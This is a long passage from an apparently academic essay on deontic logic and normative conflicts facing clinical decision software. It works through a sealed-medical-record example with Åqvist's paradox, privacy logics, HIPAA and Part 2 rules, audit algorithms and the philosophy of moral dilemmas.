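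Giving privacy absolute priority would go too far. If the slightest chance of a violation outweighs everything else, the software will never open a record, because any consent form might be a forgery. If the priority applies only when a violation is certain, it will hardly ever apply. The hospital could forbid opening a record when the chance that access is not cleared exceeds 5 per cent. But suppose ten records each have an independent 4 per cent chance of not being cleared. The software may open each of them, although the chance that at least one is not cleared is about one in three. The same rule would forbid opening all ten if the software treated that as a single act. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others face problems of this kind, and may become irrelevant, absurdly demanding or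 paradoxical. Large but finite weights seem better, although somebody then has to defend the numbers.

Averaging also puts a value on finding out whether access is cleared. Suppose again that the weights are 1 and 2, and that nine patients in ten have cleared access. A clinician who can't find out does best to open every record, for an average penalty of 0.2 per patient. If she could find out c first, she would open only the cleared records, and the average would fall to 0.1. Under the worst-case rule, the same check is worth nothing. Without checking, she leaves the record shut, for a penalty of 1, and the worst result of checking is that access isn't cleared, which leads to the same choice and the same penalty. Software that minimises the worst case therefore gains nothing by making even a free phone call about consent, unless its designers add the duty to check as a separate norm with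 its own weight.

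## When the missing fact may not be looked up

On every view that traces a conflict to missing knowledge, the remedy is to find out the missing fact. Privacy rules interfere with this, because they exist partly to stop people from finding things out.

The clinician with the sealed record lacks two facts. She doesn't know c, whether access is cleared, though she can usually find out from a register or a phone call. She also doesn't know w, whether the patient takes a drug that interacts dangerously with the one she is about to prescribe. She can learn w only from the record or from somebody who knows what the patient takes. If the patient has refused consent, she may know which norms apply to her and still have no permitted way to learn w.

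### Duties to know and prohibitions on knowing

K(A) means "the clinician knows that A". A duty to check for interactions is then a duty to know whether w is true, O(K(w) ∨ K(¬w)). A privacy rule might forbid this knowledge, which would create a normative conflict about what the clinician knows. But the rule in the sealed-record case, F(r | ¬c), forbids only opening the record. She still complies with it if she phones the pharmacist and learns what the patient takes. A rule against knowing w would prohibit the phone call as well as opening the record. It would also prohibit using software that reports only "safe" or "unsafe", since "unsafe" reveals that w is true.

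The record holder faces a similar ambiguity. Jones and Parent (2007), in *Normative-informational positions*, analyse rules about supplying information, using one operator for "j is informed that A" and another for "k brings it about that A". If the records office had to bring it about that the clinician stays uninformed, it would breach its duty as soon as the pharmacist told her. Jones and Parent read data protection law as forbidding the office only from informing her, directly or through others, so it need not stop her from learning the same thing elsewhere.

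A ban on knowing a fact can also make other duties conflict. *Towards AI Logic for Social Reasoning* (Dong, Markovich and van der Torre, 2021) describes a doctor who must treat a patient if he is ill and must not treat him without knowing what is in his medical record. If he is ill and privacy keeps her from reading the record, she ought to treat him and ought not to treat him, although neither duty mentions privacy. The clinician would face the same kind of conflict if a hospital told her to prescribe promptly but forbade her to prescribe before checking for drug interactions.

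### Åqvist's paradox

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Åqvist found in 1967 that adding knowledge to standard deontic logic has an absurd consequence. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)*, robbers are holding up a bank, and Jones, the guard, ought to know about it. It follows that the robbers ought to be holding up the bank. The same steps apply to the clinician if her patient does take the dangerous drug:

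1. O(K(w)). She ought to know that he takes it.
2. K(w) → w is a theorem of the logic of knowledge, because nobody can know something false.
3. O(K(w)) → O(w), by closure.
4. O(w). He ought to take the dangerous drug.

The argument also works in reverse, which is worse for a machine. Let h be "robbers are holding up the bank". Since K(h) → h is a theorem, so is ¬h → ¬K(h), and closure then gives O(¬h) → O(¬K(h)). Bank robberies ought not to happen, so the guard ought not to know about this one. But he also ought to know about it, and in standard deontic logic any statement follows from such a conflict. A hospital that forbids medication errors and requires its safety officer to know about the errors that occur would get the same result. As in Chisholm's example, the formalisation creates a conflict that the story does not contain.

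Hulstijn's *Need to Know* replaces knowing *that* something is so with knowing the answer to a question, and shows that Åqvist's conclusion no longer follows. In the simplest case, the formula O(K(w) ∨ K(¬w)) used above, closure yields only O(w ∨ ¬w), a harmless duty to bring about a tautology. The repair also suits hospital rules, because the people who write them don't know in advance what staff will find, and they would have to know w already to tell the clinician that she ought to know *that* w.

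The simple formula still doesn't fully repair the guard's case. He now ought to know whether there is a robbery. There ought not to be one, so by the reverse argument he also ought not to know that there is. Together these imply that he ought to know that there is no robbery, even during one. The logic describes what he would know if everyone behaved well, but he needs a duty that fits his actual situation.

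The conditional norm O(K(h) | h) avoids the difficulty if we evaluate it only among situations in which there is a robbery, because closure then gives O(h | h), which is trivial. The difficulty returns if we drop the condition. Under Grossi and colleagues' definition, once Uma learns that Sam is ill, "Sam ought to be ill" is true, because he is ill in every situation she still considers possible. The logic of Pacuit and colleagues avoids this result by allowing only acts to be obligatory.

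Jones and Parent change the other half of the formula. Their operator means only that someone has been given certain information, which may be false. Being informed that w therefore doesn't imply w, and the paradox doesn't arise. But the records office could then satisfy a duty to inform the clinician by telling her something untrue, so a separate norm has to require accuracy.

### The right to know

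A clinician's right to know what her patient takes may mean that she is allowed to find out, or that somebody has to tell her. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld separated these meanings about a century ago, and Dong and colleagues apply his scheme to knowledge. A freedom to know is a permission. A claim-right to know exists exactly when somebody else owes the person a duty to let her know. If the clinician has only a freedom, she may read a record she finds open, but the records office may ignore her calls. Dong and colleagues also mention a power to know, which lets a person create the other party's duty, for instance by making a request.

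Åqvist's paradox also arises for claim-rights. Suppose a citizen has a right to know what the city archive says about a flood in 1850. If knowledge implies truth, the archive's duty to let her know about the flood implies a duty to see to it that the flood happened. Dong and colleagues leave open whether knowledge should still imply truth inside a norm.

Dong and colleagues propose an answer for the doctor who may not know about an illness she must treat. One argument is that the patient has a right to privacy, so nobody else may know his sensitive data, including his illness. The other is that the doctor has a duty to treat the illness and can't treat what she doesn't know about, so she may know about it. The second argument wins because Dong and colleagues prefer arguments built from strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and the privacy argument relies on a rule that does allow them.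 This gives a sensible verdict for an ordinary patient, but the modeller settled the matter by choosing which rule to mark as strict. The strict rule here is that someone with a duty may know whatever she needs to know to fulfil it. If that rule really has no exceptions, a patient can never keep anything relevant from his doctor, even by refusing consent.

A right to be told may also do little for people if nobody has a duty to find out. Under a bill that the Texas Senate passed in 2017, parents of a child born with a serious illness could not sue a doctor for failing to identify it during pregnancy. Dong and colleagues point out that a court could not distinguish a doctor who identified the illness and kept quiet from one who never noticed it. The duty to tell would therefore be very hard to enforce. It is easier to enforce for software, provided that the software logs what it has retrieved.

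A logic needs operators for duty, knowledge and action to express all these positions. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) sketch such a logic, DEAL, in *Deontic logic and computer-supported computer ethics*. DEAL extends standard deontic logic with operators for what an agent knows and believes, and with the operator [a stit: A], read "agent a sees to it that A". A hospital's duty to keep its clinician informed is then O[hospital stit: K(w) ∨ K(¬w)]. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst reported that logicians had hardly studied formulas mixing these operators, and that the theorem-proving software of the time was very hard to use.

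Van den Hoven and Lokhorst discuss a principle for the action operator under which no agent can see to it that a different agent sees to something. A rule obliging the hospital to see to it that the clinician sees to it that she knows w would therefore require something impossible, and axiom D would make the rule a contradiction. The hospital can still tell her w or order her to find out.

Their privacy principle also has two parts. If Peter lacks a piece of information about John, he may not acquire it without John's consent, and if he already has it, he may not process it or pass it on without consent. Suppose the clinician treated this patient last year and remembers the drug. She would learn nothing new from opening the record, so the ban on acquiring information hardly matters. But checking the new prescription against what she remembers counts as processing that information, so the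 principle, read literally, requires her to prescribe as if she had forgotten the drug.

### Deriving what may be said from what may be known

A programmer can easily block a forbidden message, but listing every combination of permitted messages that reveals a forbidden fact is much harder. In *A Dynamic Logic for Privacy Compliance*, Aucher, Boella and van der Torre (2011) therefore write the policy in terms of knowledge and derive the permitted messages from it. A sender answers a recipient's queries, and the logic has an operator for sending a message, which changes what the recipient knows. A message is permitted if sending it doesn't lead to a state that violates the policy.

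In one example, a server holds a table that matches users to code numbers and another that matches code numbers to the websites visited. The recipient is allowed to know either table, but not which user visited which site. At first the server may release either table. Once it has released one, it may not release the other, because the recipient could combine them. The programmer writes a single norm about what the recipient may know and doesn't have to foresee the order of the requests.

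Suppose the patient's policy forbids the clinician to know that he has had treatment for addiction, and one of his drugs is used only for that purpose. Under the hospital's policy, she ought to know which drugs he takes, but naming this one would reveal the treatment. Aucher and colleagues treat a message as obligatory only if the recipient ought to know its content, doesn't know it yet, and is permitted to be sent it. Sending the drug's name is not permitted, so the records system has no duty to send it, and the clinician still lacks information she ought to have. The definition therefore gives privacy priority over safety in this case, although no one has explicitly ranked the two.

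The logic can express a violation and what should happen after it. If the sender discloses classified information by mistake, it may then have a duty to tell the recipient that the information is classified. Aucher and colleagues also distinguish two checks. The first compares the permissions and duties an organisation has set up with lawmakers' policies, and the second tests whether the organisation enforces them. A hospital could use the first check to find clashes between its own rules and the law.

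Their most troubling example concerns policies that are themselves secret. Someone asks whether a certain person is a secret agent. If the answer is "no" for everyone who isn't an agent, the reply "I cannot tell you" reveals that this person is one. The policy must therefore also forbid the person asking to know that this knowledge is forbidden. Similarly, if a hospital seals only records of addiction treatment, the message "access not cleared" reveals that the patient has such a record. In that case the clinician may not even learn c, and a machine that reports its conflict to her breaks the privacy rule.

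All of this assumes that the sender is the recipient's only source of information and never lies. A clinician also has the patient in front of her, and perhaps a bag of his medicines, so a records system can't work out everything she could infer from its answers.

### Medical privacy law

American law is less strict with clinicians than the sealed-record case might suggest. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) lets hospitals and doctors use and disclose most medical information for treatment without the patient's consent. A patient may ask for a restriction, but the hospital usually doesn't have to agree. Even if it agrees, it may still use the restricted information when it needs it to give the patient emergency treatment. State laws can be stricter.

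The Privacy Rule also permits a disclosure that someone believes in good faith to be necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to health or safety. If the clinician could open the record only when the patient really was taking a dangerous drug, she would have to open it to find out whether she was allowed to. Because the condition refers to belief instead, and she can tell whether she believes there is a threat without opening the record, the exception is usable in the way that Engesser and Ciabattoni's local norms are.

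The closest real equivalent to the sealed record is a record of treatment for substance use. The federal regulation 42 CFR Part 2 generally requires federally assisted programs to get a patient's written consent before disclosing anything that identifies him as a patient. A 2024 amendment, with a compliance date in February 2026, lets a single consent cover all future disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations, so clearance should be on file more often than before.

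A program may inform medical staff in a genuine medical emergency if the patient's prior written consent "cannot be obtained", and it must document the disclosure immediately afterwards. The phrase plainly fits an unconscious patient. It is less clear that it fits one who is awake and says no, which is the case where c is false and the conflict remains even with full information. Part 2 also addresses the secret agent problem by requiring a program that refuses a request to word its refusal so that it doesn't reveal that the person has had such treatment.

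So far these rules concern what the holder of a record may do, and they leave open whether the person asking has a right to an answer. In principle, a person can be told the truth, a falsehood, both or nothing, and Jones and Parent derive fifteen consistent combinations of duties and permissions about these outcomes. They worked with the European data protection directive of 1995, which the GDPR has since replaced. Where the directive allowed disclosure, for example to protect someone's vital interests, they conclude that the holder usually may tell the truth or stay silent, but may not lie. HIPAA's permission to disclose for treatment has much the same form, and it gives the clinician no claim-right against another hospital that ignores her request.

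The information-blocking rule, which follows from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, restricts that silence. It prohibits practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless the law requires them or an exception applies, such as those for protecting privacy and preventing harm. A health care provider breaks the rule only if it knows that the practice is unreasonable. A hospital that holds the record is therefore in roughly the following position.

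| Situation | Telling the clinician the truth | Staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA alone, disclosure for treatment | Permitted | Permitted |
| The same, with the information-blocking rule | Permitted | Forbidden if it is unreasonable interference and no exception applies |
| Part 2 record, no consent and no emergency | Forbidden | Required |

The law therefore removes many conflicts by writing exceptions into the rules, much as Wright recommends, but somebody still has to decide, while the patient is waiting, whether an exception applies. The HIPAA Security Rule requires both a procedure for obtaining electronic records in an emergency and mechanisms that record activity in the system. Many hospitals combine the two in "break the glass" access. The clinician sees a warning, enters a reason and gets the record, and a reviewer may later ask her to justify the access. The software can open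 the record without first establishing c, but it has to keep a log from which someone can establish c afterwards.

### Auditing with an incomplete log

Reviewing such a log by machine requires a formal version of the law. Few people have tried to formalize a whole regulation. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) singles out the work of DeYoung and colleagues, who translated the operational requirements of HIPAA and of an American financial privacy law into logical formulas, paragraph by paragraph.

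Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, build on those formulas. Their algorithm, `reduce`, treats logs as incomplete, so each basic statement about events is true, false or unknown. A statement may be unknown because it requires human judgement, concerns the future, or depends on data kept at another site. The algorithm replaces the known statements with their truth values, leaves the unknown ones in place, and returns the remaining policy. Auditors can run it again on this remainder when the log grows. Garg and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates, that the remainder agrees with the original policy on every extension of the log, and that it contains only statements the log left unknown.

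General rules need more care because a rule about all messages covers infinitely many possible ones. The algorithm requires each such rule to include a condition that picks out finitely many cases in the log. It checks those cases and keeps the rule for any others that appear later. Suppose a hospital must answer a patient's request for her information as soon as feasible and within thirty days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3, and the first audit returns a duty to answer her by day 33, along with the general rule. On day 11, Bob from the records department sends her a message. After the next audit, a person must still judge whether the message contained her record and whether answering was infeasible on days 3 and 7, the earlier days in the log.

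We can run the algorithm on the sealed-record case. Clearance comes from consent or an emergency, so let s be "a signed consent covers the access" and e be "there is an emergency". The log can settle s, but e takes human judgement. The logic has no operator for obligation. A policy simply describes what compliance looks like, and the clinician's two norms become

(¬t ∨ r) ∧ (¬r ∨ s ∨ e).

Either she is not prescribing or she opens the record, and either she leaves it shut or she has clearance. The table shows what remains after the usual simplification of "true" and "false".

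| What the log settles | What remains of the policy |
|---|---|
| t is true | r ∧ (¬r ∨ s ∨ e) |
| t and r are true | s ∨ e |
| t and r are true, s is false | e |
| t, r and s are true | Nothing; she complied |
| t is true, r is false | False; she broke the policy |
| t is true, s and e are false | r ∧ ¬r |

Before she acts, the remainder is that she must open the record and must have clearance if she does. Once she opens it, only the clearance is in question. If a consent form turns up later, the audit ends in her favour. If there is definitely no form, a person has to decide whether there was an emergency.

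An empty register leaves s unknown. The hospital should record s as false only after a thorough search, because the method assumes that a statement's value never changes once it is logged as true or false. A system would violate this requirement if it used the closed-world assumption to record s as false on Monday, then found the form on Tuesday.

The last row of the table shows the conflict that remains even with full information. The algorithm returns the condition r ∧ ¬r and stops, because the log doesn't yet determine whether r is true. It doesn't detect that no act could satisfy this condition. A programmer who wanted a warning before the clinician acts would have to add a test for whether the condition can still be satisfied.

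The audit is also a poor basis for deciding what to do. If the clinician does not open the record, the log shows a violation at once, but if she opens it, she may turn out to have complied. Software designed only to keep its log free of proven violations would therefore open every record whose clearance was unknown. The policy formula has no weights, so it does not represent how much worse one violation might be than the other.

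The more a law relies on judgement, the less of the work a machine can do. Garg and colleagues count 84 clauses in HIPAA about transmitting information. They estimate that the algorithm can automatically settle all the basic statements in 17 of these clauses and at least 80 per cent of them in another 24, so the other 43 rely more heavily on people. The algorithm can check acts as they happen only if a policy contains no matters of judgement and no duties about the future. The emergency exception involves judgement, so it suits a system that grants access first and reviews it later. *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) reports an implementation and evaluation of the algorithm.

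"For treatment" is another condition that a log rarely settles. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes to test it by comparing what a physician did with what someone planning only for the patient's treatment might have done. In one example, the log shows that the physician sent information at a point where no optimal treatment plan would include this, so the audit finds a violation. If her actions do fit such a plan, the result is inconclusive, since she may have had another motive. An auditor could therefore show that the clinician opened a record she had no use for, but if the record was useful for treatment, the auditor could not confirm that this was why she opened it.

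Review itself reduces patients' privacy, because access logs reveal a good deal about them. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) describes an auditing algorithm that works on encrypted logs, with low to moderate overhead compared with auditing readable ones. This protects patients while a machine checks dates, roles and consent forms. But a reviewer deciding whether there was an emergency may have to learn which drug the clinician was worried about, which reveals to one more person what the patient wanted to keep private.

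## Whether complete information would end every conflict

Suppose an audit of the sealed-record case establishes that the patient refused consent and that there was no emergency. No relevant facts are missing, but the hospital's norms still required the clinician both to open the record and to leave it shut. Perhaps only one of these was her duty all things considered, even if nobody can say which. Or perhaps she had both duties and would have done wrong whatever she did.

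In that second case she would have faced what philosophers call a genuine moral dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines one as a situation where an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad. This isn't a genuine dilemma, because preventing harm plainly matters more than returning the weapon on time.

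Jean-Paul Sartre described a harder case. During the German occupation of France, one of his students wanted to join the Free French forces and avenge his dead brother, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. Some philosophers think he lacked only information about how much difference he would make to the war. On their view, he ought to have gone if he had known that he would make a real difference, and stayed if he had known that he would make almost none. Others think his duties were equally weighty, so knowing the consequences would not have helped.

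The Encyclopedia calls a conflict "epistemic" if one duty takes priority but the agent can't tell which, and "ontological" if neither does. Everyone accepts that there are epistemic conflicts. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory doesn't allow ontological conflicts, and philosophers have seriously challenged that assumption only in the last sixty years or so.

### The argument from "ought implies can"

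*Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell, 1978) sets out the argument that has dominated the debate. Let A and B be any two acts.

1. The agent ought to do A.
2. She ought to do B.
3. She cannot do both.
4. If she ought to do A and ought to do B, she ought to do both. This is aggregation.
5. So she ought to do both.
6. If she ought to do both, she can do both, because "ought" implies "can".
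7. So she can do both, which contradicts step 3.

Under steps 1 to 3, she faces a dilemma. One must therefore deny that she does, or give up either aggregation or "ought implies can". McConnell and the philosophers Alan Donagan, Earl Conee and David Brink deny the dilemma.

Bernard Williams, the best-known defender of real conflicts, gave up aggregation. His 1965 essay, republished online as *Ethical consistency* (2009), compares conflicts of duty with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs cannot both be true has a reason to drop whichever is false, but if she discovers that she cannot satisfy two of her desires, she hasn't learned that either was a mistake, and she may go on missing whatever she gives up. Williams thought that duties resemble desires in this respect, so two sound duties can conflict because of how the world happens to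 be.

Williams later returned to the argument, and Fives (2024) explains his diagnosis with the Greek king Agamemnon, who was obliged to sacrifice his daughter and obliged not to. Agamemnon can do either, so his duties conflict with "ought implies can" only if aggregation combines them into a single duty to do both. In 1973, Bas van Fraassen also rejected aggregation. He tied what ought to be to the commands in force, and two commands that someone can obey separately don't amount to a third command to obey both at once.

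Rejecting aggregation altogether would prevent us from deriving Smith's duty to do civilian service, which depends on combining two other duties. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen accepts Williams's account of moral conflict but considers his rejection of aggregation too crude, and would allow aggregation where it respects "ought implies can". This condition needs careful wording, because simply testing whether two duties are compatible brings back van Fraassen's paradox.

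E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg instead kept aggregation and gave up "ought implies can", taking dilemmas as the counterexample. This argument persuades nobody who doubts that dilemmas exist, and according to the Encyclopedia, there may be a standoff unless defenders of dilemmas find independent reasons against the principle they reject. One such reason may be that a debtor who has gambled away the money arguably still ought to repay it on Friday, although he can't. Peter Graham, in a 2011 paper whose abstract appears on PhilArchive, also argues that the principle is false, though he suggests that a restricted version may be true.

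McConnell's case for aggregation is fairly modest. The principle seems natural, and obligation behaves much like necessity, for which the corresponding rule holds, though the analogy is imperfect. Aggregation looks easier to give up than the other principle when duties conflict, because it would give the agent a duty to do both things, which she cannot do.

### An argument that does not need aggregation

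Brink's scepticism about dilemmas rests on other principles, which he considers more secure. The Encyclopedia gives an argument of this type and recommends that opponents of dilemmas rely on it. Someone who has promised to meet two friends at the same hour in different towns can meet one only by missing the other. If duties extend to whatever fulfilling them makes unavoidable, this person both ought to meet each friend and ought not to, which contradicts axiom D.

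Defenders of dilemmas usually reply that her promise to one friend gives her a duty to meet him but no duty to stand up the other. This reply does not work for the clinician's conflict, because one norm requires an act and another forbids the same act. Her conflict therefore contradicts D without relying on other principles, and anyone who thinks that her dilemma is genuine has to reject D.

D is hard to reject because it follows from two principles that seem true by definition: whatever is obligatory is permitted, and whatever is permitted is not forbidden. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, shows how someone could still reject it by separating two senses of "obligatory". An act is weakly obligatory if every alternative to it is wrong. It is strongly obligatory if every alternative is wrong and the act itself is permitted. The two senses coincide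 when at least one option is permitted. When every option is wrong, every option is weakly obligatory but none is strongly obligatory.

If opening the record and leaving it shut are both wrong, the clinician has two weak obligations and no strong one. D fails for weak obligations and holds for strong ones. Vallentyne considers the strong sense more important because only it guides action. If the clinician has a weak obligation to open the record, leaving it shut would be a violation, but opening it may be no better.

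Conee agrees that strong obligations cannot conflict, and he argues that in morality weak ones can't either. Vallentyne reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. In a dilemma, each of two incompatible acts is morally obligatory.
2. If an act is morally obligatory, the agent has to perform it to satisfy morality.
3. If she has to perform it to satisfy morality, she performs it in all the morally best lives still open to her.
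4. So she performs both acts in each of those lives, which is impossible.

The definition of Pacuit and colleagues rules out conflicting obligations for the same reason.

Vallentyne objects to the third premise because it assumes that morality judges an agent's options by comparing them with one another. Some standards aren't comparative. If a club forbids its members to break promises, a member who has made two incompatible promises will break the rule whatever he does. He can choose the least bad option, but that doesn't make it good enough under the rule. Conee noticed that his premise was demanding and offered to replace "best" with "good enough". Vallentyne answers that this helps only if "good enough" is comparative, as in "at least as good as half of the alternatives". If it means "breaks no promise", there may be no life that is good enough, and the argument fails.

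In the models of standard deontic logic, the same dispute is about whether every situation has at least one acceptable world. Vallentyne concludes that logic can't decide this for morality, because the answer depends on what morality requires.

The two agree that the rules of a club can leave a member with no permitted option. Conee denies only that morality can do so. A hospital's rulebook is more like the rules of a club, and nothing guarantees that it always leaves staff a permitted option. Even a conclusive argument against moral dilemmas would therefore not show that software following the rulebook will always have a permitted option.

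Donagan's view is closer to repairing a rulebook. He held that moral rules have no exceptions, and that apparent exceptions are conditions already built into them. By stipulation, the clinician's duty to check in the sealed-record case has no tacit condition about clearance, so Donagan would have to say that the case is misdescribed. He may be right about morality, but a program can apply tacit conditions only if someone writes them down.

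Donagan did allow conflicts that an agent brings on herself by doing wrong, such as making two promises she knows are incompatible. McConnell likewise reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts that arise through no fault of the agent. Thomas Hill replies that morality should tell people how to act rightly from now on, whatever they did before. The clinician did not write either of the hospital's norms, so Donagan's exception does not apply to her, though it might apply to the hospital.

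### Two equal claims, with every fact known

People who deny that dilemmas exist can attribute any hard case to ignorance. McConnell points out that historians and physicists may have evidence for each of two incompatible hypotheses, and that this doesn't show that both are wrong. Similarly, one of the clinician's duties may outweigh the other even though nobody knows which. This defence is legitimate but very easy to make, since no example could refute it.

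Complete information helps less when two claims are exactly alike. The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus described a doctor who has two patients in equal need and can save only one. Greenspan (1983) reads Marcus as denying that this doctor is merely uncertain about which patient to save. If he knows everything about both patients, and they have the same prognosis, wishes and claim on him, he has no further fact to learn. Ranking his rules won't help either, since both duties come from the same rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, for example, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live and tells her that both will die if she refuses. The duties to the conjoined twins also came from a single rule, but the twins' prospects were very different.

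Brink accepts that such conflicts have no solution but denies that they are dilemmas. He argues that the doctor has a prima facie duty to each patient, but that his only all-things-considered duty is the disjunctive duty to save one or the other. People ordinarily reason this way about charity. Someone who can afford only one useful donation ought to give it to one of several good causes, and few would say that she does wrong no matter which she picks. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) makes a similar point about equally needy people, since failing to benefit someone isn't always wrong. But it limits this point to people who have no particular claim on the agent's help, and both of Marcus's patients arguably have such a claim on their doctor.

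The disjunctive answer also works better for duties to act than for prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some defenders of dilemmas make this point, and it classes Sophie's case as one in which every option is forbidden. "Save one of them" is an acceptable instruction to a doctor with two patients, but it is less obvious that "violate one of these two prohibitions" makes the violation permissible. For the clinician, the disjunction "open the record or leave it shut" excludes nothing, so if her duties really were equal, Brink's view would imply that she may do either.

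Even with complete information, Marcus's doctor could not determine which patient to save, because their cases are symmetrical. Brink and Marcus can agree on this, but they disagree about whether the doctor wrongs the patient he does not save.

### Regret and wrongdoing

To argue that dilemmas are real, Williams and Marcus pointed to the guilt people feel after choosing. Sartre's student will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother if he joins the Free French, or about not fighting if he stays, and in either case it seems right that he should. But guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong whichever he chooses.

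McConnell replies that the feeling may be regret. Regret is appropriate whenever something good is lost or something bad happens, even if nobody could have prevented it. The Encyclopedia gives the example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, has to amputate his leg on the battlefield without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she acted wrongly. Remorse and guilt include the belief that one has done wrong. Insisting that the student ought to feel guilt, and not only regret, therefore assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

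Critics also deny that guilt and apologies always indicate wrongdoing. The parent of the choking child owed the friend an apology for missing lunch, but as *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* points out, one can owe an apology without having done wrong. The Encyclopedia describes another case, in which a boy on a sled slides under a car and dies. The driver had the right of way, was within the speed limit and could not have seen the boy, yet he feels something very like guilt. Most people understand this, and would find it strange if he simply observed that he was not to blame.

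These replies seem sufficient. We also can't use regret to tell a real conflict from missing information. Suppose the clinician doesn't open the record, the patient is harmed, and his signed consent arrives in the post the next day. She will regret her choice, but her duties never conflicted, because the patient had consented to access.

### Marcus's definition of consistent rules

Marcus showed that rules can produce a dilemma without contradicting each other. She called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there.

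The hospital's two norms, O(r | t) and F(r | ¬c), require the following:

| Risky prescription, t | Access cleared, c | What the norms require | Can she obey both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Open the record | Yes |
| True | False | Open it and leave it shut | No |
| False | True | Nothing | Yes |
| False | False | Leave it shut | Yes |

If every patient consented on admission, the two rows with c false would never occur and staff could always obey both norms. The norms are therefore consistent in Marcus's sense, but they still conflict in our world whenever t is true and c is false. The conflict comes from both the norms and the facts, which fits Williams's view that conflict depends on how the world happens to be. This also suggests that the hospital can reduce such conflicts without changing either norm, by asking patients for consent when they arrive.

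Knowing that the rules are consistent does not help anyone who is already in that row. The Encyclopedia makes this point about defence lawyers, who must keep their clients' confidences and must also tell the court when a client commits perjury. Lawyers could easily fulfil both duties if clients never lied under oath, but some clients do.

Marcus's definition is also very permissive. Suppose a drafter wrote "open the record if the prescription is risky" and "do not open the record if the prescription is risky". These rules conflict whenever they apply, but the definition counts them as consistent because there is a possible world in which nobody ever prescribes a risky drug. It would count an unconditional order to open the record and an unconditional ban on opening it as inconsistent. The definition is enough to rebut the charge that a dilemma proves a moral code incoherent, but a hospital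 checking its software needs to know whether staff can obey the rules in every situation that may realistically arise on its wards.

### Sorting conflicts by what would remove them

| Example | What would remove the conflict |
|---|---|
| The register has no entry for the patient, and the software treats access as not cleared | A further fact, such as a signed consent form |
| The patient has refused consent, and the hospital has never compared safety with privacy | A priority or an exception |
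| A doctor can save only one of two patients whose claims are exactly equal | No fact about the patients and no reason for preferring one |

One can place a conflict in this table by listing the unknown facts and working out which duties would follow from each way they could turn out. If the conflict disappears in some of these cases, learning more might remove it. If it remains in all of them, further inquiry into those facts will not help. The list has to include facts that affect how much a duty matters, as well as facts that determine whether it applies. Sartre's student knew that both duties applied to him, but not how much use he would be as a soldier. The clinician might find that the drug interaction causes only a mild rash, in which case few people would think that she ought to override a refusal.

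If a conflict remains even with complete information, the next step is to hold the facts fixed and ask whoever is responsible for the norms for a priority or an exception, with a reason they would accept in other cases of the same type. For example, a hospital could justify putting safety first because death is irreversible, but not because the clinician is already at the keyboard on this occasion.

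We can test whether a reason for ranking one claim above the other could exist by swapping the two claims. If we swap the patients' names in Marcus's doctor case, the description of the case stays the same, so any reason for saving one patient is equally a reason for saving the other. The hospital can still adopt a convention, such as tossing a coin, but this doesn't show that one patient had a stronger claim. If we swap safety and privacy in the sealed-record case, we get a different case, in which the danger is to the patient's secrets and the refusal protects his body, so there may be a reason for ranking one above the other.

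This last step can show that a conflict has no reasoned solution only when the claims are exactly alike, which is probably rare outside philosophers' examples. When the claims differ, failing to find a priority is weak evidence that none exists, as McConnell's comparison with history and physics suggests. If the hospital's ethics committee meets for a year and cannot rank safety against privacy, there may be no ranking, or the committee may have missed the reason for one.

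## What a machine should do while a conflict stands

An ethics committee can spend a year ranking safety and privacy, but software advising a clinician who is about to prescribe may have only minutes. In that time, it has to pick either act, choose the less serious violation, ask for the missing fact, refer the case to a person, or do nothing.

### What the formal views recommend

The table applies the main approaches to the sealed-record case. In the "true" and "false" columns, the system knows the value of c. The norms are O(r | t) and F(r | ¬c), without the closed-world assumption. Where an approach needs a ranking or weights, privacy ranks above safety, with a weight of 2 for privacy and 1 for safety.

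| Approach | c true | c false | c unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Open | Contradiction, so everything is obligatory | Open, and infer that c is true |
| Horty's ranked defaults | Open | Leave shut | Open |
| Wright's consistent law | Open | No enforceable duty until an authority rules | Open |
| Minimal and adaptive deontic logics | Open | Two opposed duties and no verdict | Open |
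| Jiminy's stakeholders | Open | Whatever its norms about who prevails require | Open |
| Knowledge-based obligation (Pacuit and colleagues) | Open | Leave shut | No obligation either way |
| Least bad worst case (Engesser and Ciabattoni) | Open | Leave shut | Leave shut |
| Lowest expected cost | Open | Leave shut | Open if c is more likely than not |

When c is unknown, the first five approaches have the machine open the record, but only because the prohibition requires ¬c and nobody has established ¬c. If the hospital adds the closed-world assumption, these five give the same answer as when c is false, so how the hospital treats a missing entry can matter more than which of the five it adopts.

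"Ask" does not appear in any cell of the table. The two norms cover only opening the record, so a system can recommend a phone call only if somebody has listed phoning among the available acts or written a norm that requires it.

### Picking an act, or weighing the violations

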